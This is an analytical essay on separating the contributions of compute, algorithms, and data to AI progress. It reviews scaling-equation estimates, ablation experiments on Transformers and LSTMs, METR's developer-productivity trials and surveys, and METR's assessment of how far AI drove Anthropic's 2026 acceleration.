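The main weakness of the standard equation is that later models have usually also been larger, which makes the effects of date and compute hard to separate. The estimates depend on differences in size among models of the same age, which are small compared with the growth from year to year. A correlation of 0.9 between the date and the logarithm of compute makes the estimate of each effect about 2.3 times as uncertain as it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.98 makes it 5 times as uncertain.

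Ho and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and their results show signs of it. The first version of their paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months around the 8-month estimate. The published version kept the estimate but gave an interval of 2 to 22 months. In their preferred fit, nearly all the algorithmic gain also came from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters. Anson Ho later reported that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this, although the combined rate was more stable.

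The Llama comparison was meant to keep gains from algorithms out of the estimate of k. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead used all models with known compute, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22, and estimated algorithmic progress fell from a factor of 6 a year to 2.7. The larger models in that sample tend to be newer and better designed, so the higher k includes some of the gains from algorithms. The Llama-based estimate is more believable, but it rests on twelve models from one company and assumes that compute helps OpenAI's or Google's models as much as it helped Meta's.

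Differences in size within a single year can also mislead, because developers choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they make this choice after seeing how good their algorithms are. The standard equation ignores differences in algorithm quality between developers. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with worse algorithms use more data to compensate, it overestimates progress.

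Developers with better algorithms could plausibly train on either more data or less. A company with skilled engineers may be good at both algorithms and collecting data, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for a huge training run. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with true algorithmic progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

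Controlled experiments hint that Ho and colleagues' fit puts q, the exponent for data, too low. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed and vary the amount of data find that q is about 0.37, while the fit gives about 0.04. Suppose the data part of the loss falls by 4.3% a year at a fixed dataset size. That is worth three times as much data if q is 0.04, but only 13% more if q is 0.37. Whitfill's factor of nine is the ratio of the two exponents, and it would stretch an 8-month halving time to six years.

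A correction that large seems unlikely. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The family-based estimate doesn't use the suspect exponent, and it gives a faster rate than the original estimate. Still, the disagreement over q shows how little we can learn from the historical record about the effect of data or compute alone.

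### Better data or better algorithms?

If s rises, developers may have found better training methods or bought better data, and the equation cannot separate the two.

The size of the estimated gains suggests that data matters a great deal. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho doubts that the differences between their designs, which are not large, could explain such a gain. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic data written by other models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Another possible explanation for the large estimates is that some improvements help more at larger scales, as experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest.

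Whether progress comes from training methods or from data affects what a forecaster should expect. A published method is easy to copy and keeps working, but data has to be bought or generated for each new skill, so progress from data depends on budgets. Developers also rarely include the compute used to generate synthetic data in the figure for the model they train on it, so the equation counts some of the gains from compute as algorithmic progress.

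Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to limit this error by leaving out distilled models. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5× per year. That is mildly reassuring, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation or how much synthetic data they generated, so both probably remain in the filtered sample.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's estimate is so high partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. A split of capability growth should include only frontier progress, the extra capability that better algorithms give the most advanced models, but catch-up progress is much easier to measure.

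Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then traced how the smallest amount of compute used to reach each score level fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gave about 57-fold. Declines at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold.

In the comments on the post, a critic argued that this spread made the method unreliable, and blamed two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher removed both and got estimates of 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim about those models. Other objections still apply. Newer developers may have aimed at these benchmarks more directly, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which a count of training compute leaves out. Scher's overall guess of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, makes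 some allowance for such doubts.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can train on a leading model's outputs and already know that the capability is possible. Using Scher's figure of 20 times a year in the accounting split, with compute growing 4.5 times a year, would attribute 67% of the growth to algorithms. But part of that 20-fold gain is possible only because someone else first used a large amount of compute at the frontier.

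Algorithmic progress at the frontier is hard to measure because nobody knows how much compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model. Researchers more often observe how little compute 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. The two comparisons give the same estimate of savings only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Even among leading models, the figure depends on which ones are counted. Ho, Denain and colleagues' figure of 6 times a year is for the most capable models of their time. For the models with the best algorithms, whatever their size, it was 9 times a year. The two groups can differ because a company can build the most capable model with ordinary algorithms and a very large training run.

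### The missing compute figures

All these methods require knowing how much compute developers used. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI research could speed itself up, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that data on training compute since 2024 is scarce.

At 0.55 units a year on the capability scale and a k of 0.168, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold, algorithms supplied the remaining factor of about 6. That factor would be 13 if training compute grew only twofold, and 2.6 if it grew tenfold. Nobody outside the companies can say which of these is closest for the newest models. Developers have also shifted effort into post-training, and they rarely publish how much compute that takes.

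Cunningham and colleagues list several other gaps:

- **Experimental compute.** This is the compute that companies use for research trials instead of final training runs. One estimate puts it at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, but its share of total research spending is unknown, as is what the company used it for.
- **Inference for research.** They found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems that help with research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the starting level.
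- **Data.** Estimates of what companies spend on it barely exist.
- **Staff.** Published headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees.

Gaps in the data on training compute also affect forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each added ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current effect at about 9%. Their calculation assumes algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. Substituting Anson Ho's estimate of 10 and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the current effect would be large enough to keep progress accelerating. However, high estimates of algorithmic progress often come with a low k, which would raise the threshold again. Better figures for training compute would help to settle which combination of algorithmic progress and k is right.

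### When better algorithms need more compute

Even perfect records would not show how far better algorithms themselves depend on compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into a model borrowed from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = θ·A<sup>1−β</sup>·E<sup>λ</sup>

A is now algorithmic efficiency, the factor that multiplies training compute to give effective compute. E is experimental compute, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises. Both are positive.

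The growth rate of A, written g<sub>A</sub>, is dA/dt divided by A:

g<sub>A</sub> = θ·A<sup>−β</sup>·E<sup>λ</sup>

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how that growth rate itself changes. With g<sub>E</sub> for the growth rate of experimental compute:

(dg<sub>A</sub>/dt) / g<sub>A</sub> = λ·g<sub>E</sub> − β·g<sub>A</sub>

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the left side is zero, so:

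g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β)·g<sub>E</sub>

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. The two rates return to this ratio after a disturbance. If algorithms improve faster than the ratio implies, the right side of the previous equation turns negative and progress slows. When λ is 1, a small deviation from the ratio halves in about the time experimental compute takes to double, recently a matter of months.

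Now suppose that λ/β is 1, and that training and experimental compute both quadruple every year. Algorithmic efficiency then quadruples too. Effective compute doubles four times a year, twice because of compute and twice because of algorithms, so the accounting split is half and half. In the model, algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed, so it would be a mistake to read the split causally and expect algorithms to keep contributing two doublings a year.

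| Growth of compute | Doublings of effective compute a year, if algorithms are independent | Doublings a year in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 4 | 4 |
| 2× a year | 3 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 0 in the long run |

Algorithms would keep improving after compute stopped growing, despite the zero in the last row, because researchers would still have a fixed stock of chips for experiments. But each further gain would take longer. With β and λ both equal to 1, algorithmic efficiency would grow 2.4 times in the first year after compute stopped growing, 1.6 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. After ten years it would have risen about 15-fold, whereas quadrupling every year would have produced a million-fold gain. All sustained exponential growth in this example depends on growing compute, even though compute receives only half the credit.

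A value of λ/β near 1 is also realistic. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. In the model, the ratio of algorithmic progress to compute growth equals λ/β when training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Measuring the accounting split more precisely would therefore give a better value for λ/β, but it would not show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. The records would look the same if algorithms quadrupled in efficiency every year regardless of compute, as long as compute kept growing steadily.

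The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI systems first reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate.

### What would refute the compute model?

The model holds only if compute is the sole input that limits research, with no separate role for researchers or for AI systems that do their work. Compute and algorithms must also combine as a simple product. Experimental and training compute must grow together, and growth must stay steady long enough for the ratio to settle.

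Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions, that with algorithms held fixed, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and data, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but it is not evidence that algorithms depend on experiments, because the algorithms in each family never changed.

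Adding human researchers makes little difference while their numbers grow slowly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, and with a labor share of two thirds in research, halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same parameters, human staff growth alone would sustain algorithmic progress of about 1.35 times a year after compute stopped growing. AI could raise that to 2.4 times a year if it made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model's central assumption excludes this feedback from AI to AI research, the effect many people most want to measure.

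The history of individual innovations is also evidence against a strict dependence of algorithmic progress on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, as the model predicts. But half of the 36 would still have been possible under a very strict cap, such as the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight modern chips. This count does not weight innovations by their importance, so if the few that needed the most compute produced most of the gains, a cap could have slowed progress far more than the count suggests.

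Recent trends challenge the model more directly. It was built on a time horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it makes that growth proportional to the growth of compute. METR's newer test gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. If the growth of total research compute did not speed up to match, the proportional relationship has already failed. METR is confident that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is some evidence that it has. This evidence is not conclusive, because experimental compute could have grown faster than training compute, and the companies do not publish how much they use.

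A clear refutation would be if algorithms kept improving at the old pace after growth in research compute slowed. The slowdown would have to last longer than the model's adjustment period of months, and the measure of progress would have to exclude catch-up. Companies could find out sooner by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the staff, or both.

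## What do experiments show about single causes?

Compute and algorithms have historically risen together, but an experimenter can hold one fixed and change the other. The earlier example of compute and algorithms relied on an assumption about how well a model with new compute and old algorithms would perform, but an experimenter can train that model and measure its performance. In studies of people, an experimenter can randomly assign who works with AI, so that skill and task difficulty don't differ systematically between the groups. The result holds for the scale, tools and participants in the experiment, and only for the driver that the experimenter actually controlled.

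### Removing one innovation at a time

The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each training step), and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The compute-equivalent gain is this amount divided by the compute the original model needed. A gain of 2 means the older method needs twice the compute for the same result.

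Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 5%. Moving one normalization step earlier in the network gave a 1.87-fold gain, one of the largest.

The combined gain from these replacements was smaller than the product of their separate gains. For four of them, that product was 3.55-fold, but when the researchers made all four at once, the gain was only 1.33-fold. For the whole set, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the product was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An old part probably works worse in a system designed around its replacement than it did in older systems.

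Removing innovations one at a time therefore gives them too much combined credit. The same happens in the earlier example, where removing compute from the finished product lowers the result by 9 points and removing algorithms lowers it by 8, which adds up to 17 points of credit for a rise of 11.

Measuring each improvement as it is added keeps the combined gains from exceeding the total. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, or 4.4% per step on average. The steps multiply to exactly 33 because each one starts from the previous record. The credit each idea gets still depends on the order, since it might have been worth more or less if someone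 had tried it earlier. But the fixed hardware rules out faster chips as a cause of the gain, which isn't possible with the historical record.

### Why the gain depends on the amount of compute

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress increased AI training efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested innovations from that period at small scale and accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding other studies' estimates for the innovations it could not test. To look for the rest of the gain, its researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, with up to 29 million parameters.

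The Transformers improved faster with compute. With C as training compute and 1.9 as the irreducible loss, the fitted curves have this form:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = a·C<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: L − 1.9 = b·C<sup>−0.093</sup>

The two designs have the same loss when a·C<sub>LSTM</sub><sup>−0.067</sup> = b·C<sub>T</sub><sup>−0.093</sup>, where C<sub>T</sub> is the Transformer's compute. Solving for the LSTM's compute gives:

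C<sub>LSTM</sub> ∝ C<sub>T</sub><sup>0.093/0.067</sup> = C<sub>T</sub><sup>1.39</sup>

The gain is C<sub>LSTM</sub> divided by C<sub>T</sub>, so it grows as C<sub>T</sub><sup>0.39</sup>. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Starting from a gain of 8 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, close to the measured value, the curves imply the following:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
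|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 48 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 290 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,200 |

If the slopes were equal, the gain from switching to Transformers would be 8 in every row. Because the slopes differ, the gain from the same switch varies from row to row.

The gain at a given compute level also depends on whether that level is the old model's or the new one's. A Transformer trained with 10<sup>22</sup> operations has a gain of 4,200 over an LSTM. But a Transformer would need about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to match an LSTM trained with 10<sup>22</sup>, a gain of only 400. The larger number describes progress at the frontier and the smaller one describes catch-up, and they differ tenfold even though both come from the same curves.

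The paper extrapolates its results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, its figure for the frontier in 2023. The first version, from November 2025, accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold. The November 2026 revision lowers this to 3,360-fold, including a factor of 352 from the change from LSTM to Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Besides the new architecture, these include a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. The rest of the gain is a factor of less than 3.

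The estimated total halved in a year and is still uncertain. The largest model in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the estimate assumes that the curves hold for nearly five more powers of ten. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The researchers found little earlier work on training LSTMs at different scales, and better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap between the slopes. They also ran no experiments on training data.

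The difference in slope itself is better supported because it appears within the range of the experiments. It matters for attribution because developers have increased the compute in their training runs about fourfold a year since the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Each increase raised the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM without any new discovery. An equation that makes efficiency depend on the date, as Ho and colleagues' does, counts that rise as algorithmic progress, even though the rise would have stopped if compute had stopped growing.

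The choice of the older method matters just as much. The paper considers a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who projects the 63% into the future may therefore see no improvement over the models that companies already have, even if every measurement is correct.

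### Can algorithms improve without more compute?

If most large gains appear only at large scale, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. It classifies the Transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and layer normalization and rotary position encoding as compute-independent.

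They then trained small models at two scales. Together, the compute-independent innovations gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. So some progress is possible with little hardware, and Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can slow the progress of language models but not stop it.

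The experiment supports the first half of their classification better than the second. A method that goes from harmful to neutral may become valuable at a larger scale, but these runs didn't reach that scale. For the large gains, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results. For example, they put the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 by comparing the compute used for the original Transformers with that used for rival translation systems of similar quality, which differed in more than one respect. The classification isn't settled either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the mixture of experts as a fixed gain of at most 2 over the period it covers, while Sanderson and colleagues put it at about 7 and growing with scale.

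Both sets of experiments suggest that researchers with little compute will overlook some good ideas. If an innovation looks useless or harmful in a small trial, they have no reason to test it with more compute. These results are indirect experimental evidence for the link between compute and discovery that Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model.

### Developers with and without AI

AI also drives its own progress when it speeds up the people who do AI research. Experiments on this effect need human participants.

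METR ran the best-known of these experiments between February and June 2025. According to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

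The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was reasonably well established for those developers and tools. It is weak evidence about other people or later AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, also stressed to Davison that the trial measured only time, which is one aspect of productivity.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It reported the results in February, along with reasons not to rely on them (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were about 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

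The experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Random assignment can't correct for a developer's choice of which tasks to submit, because that choice happens first. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time needed by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, an average saving of 27%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 13%. Even a trial that measured this 13% exactly would underestimate the saving across all ten tasks by about half.

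The experiment also lost tasks after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the measured average time without AI was too short, which made AI look less useful than it was. Recorded times had become unreliable too, since developers who leave an AI agent to work on one task often do another in the meantime.

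*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, gives some idea of the size of the selection problem. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI therefore helped more where developers expected it to, so the tasks they held back probably had above-average gains. But nobody has data on the missing tasks, which may have been more extreme than any that developers submitted.

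METR randomized the use of AI within each trial, but the difference between the trials is an ordinary before-and-after comparison. It therefore doesn't establish that better AI turned a 19% slowdown into an 18% speed-up within a year. The tools changed between the trials, but so did the developers' experience with them, the tasks they submitted and their pay, which fell from $150 an hour to $50. The first figure also covers all sixteen developers and the second only the ten who came back, so part of the difference could come from the change in participants.

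METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its raw estimates of the speed-up are likely too low. That seems right, since the known biases mostly lower the estimates. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and should not be quoted as a description of current ones. These trials cannot show how large the speed-up is now.

### Asking people instead

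Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because nobody has to give it up to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their output. The median answer was 3× for speed and between 1.4× and 2× for the value of their work, which METR asked about in three differently worded questions.

The difference between speed and value comes from people doing things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. The work was ten times faster, but if the dashboard was worth only an hour of the researcher's time, it added no more value than an hour of ordinary work. Value is the more relevant measure of whether AI is speeding up AI research.

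Respondents also put their value gain a year earlier, in March 2025, at 1.3×. METR's first trial was under way then and found that AI slowed developers down. The two results could both be right, because the groups did different work and the trial measured time rather than value. But the trial's participants believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed by the same factor, 3× would shrink to 2×, though nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same.

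METR had other reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the responses of seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions. It could see the resulting work of two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

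Counts of output don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can also mislead. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, summarized in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, followed more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After a company introduced coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30% on average, with no statistically significant rise in software releases. Human review had become the bottleneck, and the time from submitting a change to merging it grew by 49%. Companies chose when to adopt the agents, so this was not an experiment, but it still casts doubt on inferring research progress from code volume. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but assumes that a line of code is worth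 as much as before.

METR has considered several ways to fix its trials, including shorter experiments and higher pay for participants. It has also considered giving every participant the same set of tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones AI does best.

### Random people, but not random models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) used fixed tasks to study how a model's size affects the people who work with it. Three hundred professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of thirteen language models or with none. The translators finished 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the model's training compute.

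A later experiment used the same design but split the gains between compute and algorithms. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as analyzing an experiment or revising a financial report, again with one of thirteen models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The study attributes 56% of that gain to compute and 44% to algorithms.

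A public trial registry has an entry that appears to be for the experiment in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). According to the entry, a computer would assign individuals to the different models at random. This is a sound way to compare the models because if people finish sooner with one than with another, the reason is the model or chance, not that better workers chose it.

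The split takes several further steps:

1. Relating task time to the model's release date gives a fall of 0.0069 a month in the logarithm of time, or 0.083 a year.
2. Relating task time to training compute gives a fall of 0.061 for every tenfold increase in compute.
3. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which is 0.785 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Compute's contribution is therefore 0.785 × 0.061, or 0.048 a year.
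4. The remaining 0.035 goes to algorithms.

These rounded figures give compute 58% rather than the 56% in the study's abstract, a discrepancy too small to matter.

Randomization does not cover the second step, because the experiment randomly assigned people to models but did not randomly assign compute to models. The high-compute models were generally also newer, with better algorithms and data, so the second step's estimate of the effect of compute includes any gains from these. Randomizing people does not remove this problem of compute and calendar time rising together.

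The error could be large. Suppose that, among the thirteen models, those with ten times as much compute were released 0.6 years later on average. The slope of 0.061 would then include 0.6 years of algorithmic progress. The only values that fit both slopes are an algorithmic gain of 0.067 a year and a compute gain of 0.021 per tenfold increase. Compute's share would fall from 58% to 20%. If the gap in release dates were 0.3 years, the share would be 44%. If the sample included enough small new models to remove the link between date and compute, the original 58% would stand.

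The estimate in the second step is also too imprecise to show how much of the gain came from compute. Its standard error is 0.059, almost as large as the slope. Even if the yearly total of 0.083 is taken as exact, the 95% interval for compute's share runs from about −50% to 170%, so the data are compatible with compute supplying none of the gain or all of it. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard error treats 316 completed tasks as separate evidence about compute. Compute differed only among thirteen models, and one unusually good or bad model could change the slope.

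The translators' results don't help narrow this down. Using their 12.3% in the third step would attribute more than the whole yearly gain to compute. Translation is different work, and compute may not affect every task equally.

The effect also differs by outcome. When graders scored answers that the models produced without human help, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. When people used the models, their grades stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they had. The interval for the effect of compute on those grades runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.3, which excludes 0.51. Users improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. An attribution based on the models' own scores would therefore credit compute with a gain in quality that users did not get.

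In the last step, the 44% is a remainder, so it includes anything other than measured compute that improved over time. The study itself counts users' learning as part of it. The public registration lists the effect of compute on productivity as the main result and does not mention a split, though the full analysis plan is not public.

A better experiment would also control how the models differ. A developer could train models using an old recipe and a new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute, and then randomly assign people to the four models. Comparing models with the same recipe would isolate the effect of compute, and comparing models with the same compute would isolate the combined effect of algorithms and data. The experiment would also show whether the new recipe helps more when compute is larger, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest it might.

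## How much of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 was due to AI?

METR could not settle this question with an experiment, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's last year without its AI model, Claude. Instead, it argued mainly by elimination. It considered other possible causes, judged that they were not enough to explain the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

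METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to the extracts thezvi reproduces, the company supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, records of which staff had produced which advances, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics.

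METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is rightly wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the AECI estimate of 1.9, which covers only the statistical noise in one index. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they still disagree among themselves. METR also had a reason to expect less acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and progress relies on growing compute. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

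### How solid is the doubling?

The estimate depends on which statistical method, benchmarks and models METR uses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the different analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the analyses came out close to two, according to Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

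Anthropic may have started from a low baseline, which is a specific reason to expect the figure of 1.4 and to give it more attention than the other low results. METR suggests that the company was catching up with its rivals, or that its models had been less closely tuned to the tests than theirs. Anthropic estimates that its best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year before the break, so a 1.9-fold pace is about 26 points a year. If a company at the frontier would have gained 17 points a year in the earlier period, the same 26 points would be only a 1.5-fold acceleration.

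Anthropic may have used AI to catch up with its competitors, so catching up doesn't rule out AI as the cause of its acceleration. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company that has taken the lead can no longer accelerate by catching up.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published a study in late 2026 of how AI affects its own research, and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to the AECI. Yet many OpenAI employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. This is poor evidence about AI's effect at Anthropic, because the two companies differ in many other ways, including how useful their models are for research. But it does make it more likely that a low baseline, or some other cause particular to Anthropic, contributed to Anthropic's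 acceleration.

The strongest objection, according to Rodriguez, is that Mythos may have been a one-off jump. The philosopher Toby Ord allows for a jump from the model's much larger training run and finds a pace of about 1.4 times the old one. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend, and subtracting that from the year's 26 points leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old pace. This treats all 5.8 points as a jump, though some of them could be the start of a steeper slope.

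As thezvi argued, the unreleased models are evidence against a one-off jump. But only three of them are recent. METR calls these Models 2, 3 and 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Three models from about four months are not much data for estimating a slope.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out in reply to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part of its analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's account of why METR believes its result is fair, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether Ord is wrong.

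The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it.

The AECI also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, such as programming problems with known answers. METR gives this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index could also lead to an underestimate, because it can miss progress if its hardest questions are too easy. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

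### How METR eliminated the other causes

METR's most confident conclusion is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for several kinds of training.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis from Forecasting AI Futures, argues instead that the jump at Mythos Preview came largely from bigger or better pretraining (the initial training on text), and speculates that the run took around 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That much compute would be about what the industry's long-term trend predicts, but it could still have been a large step for Anthropic, because companies increase compute in steps and a steady average over several years can hide a big one. METR saw the actual figures, so its confidence should count for more than an outside guess, but readers still cannot tell how METR treated a single large step within a steady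 trend.

According to Rodriguez's summary, METR thinks that hiring, new data or research breakthroughs may have started the acceleration, but that they can't explain why it has lasted.

A single breakthrough or new dataset brings only a one-off jump in progress. The effect of a hiring spree lasts longer because the new staff keep working, but it also fades as improvements get harder to find. Progress stays at twice the old pace only if some input keeps growing faster than it used to, as Anthropic's use of AI has. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 1% of the company's AI research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, although it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

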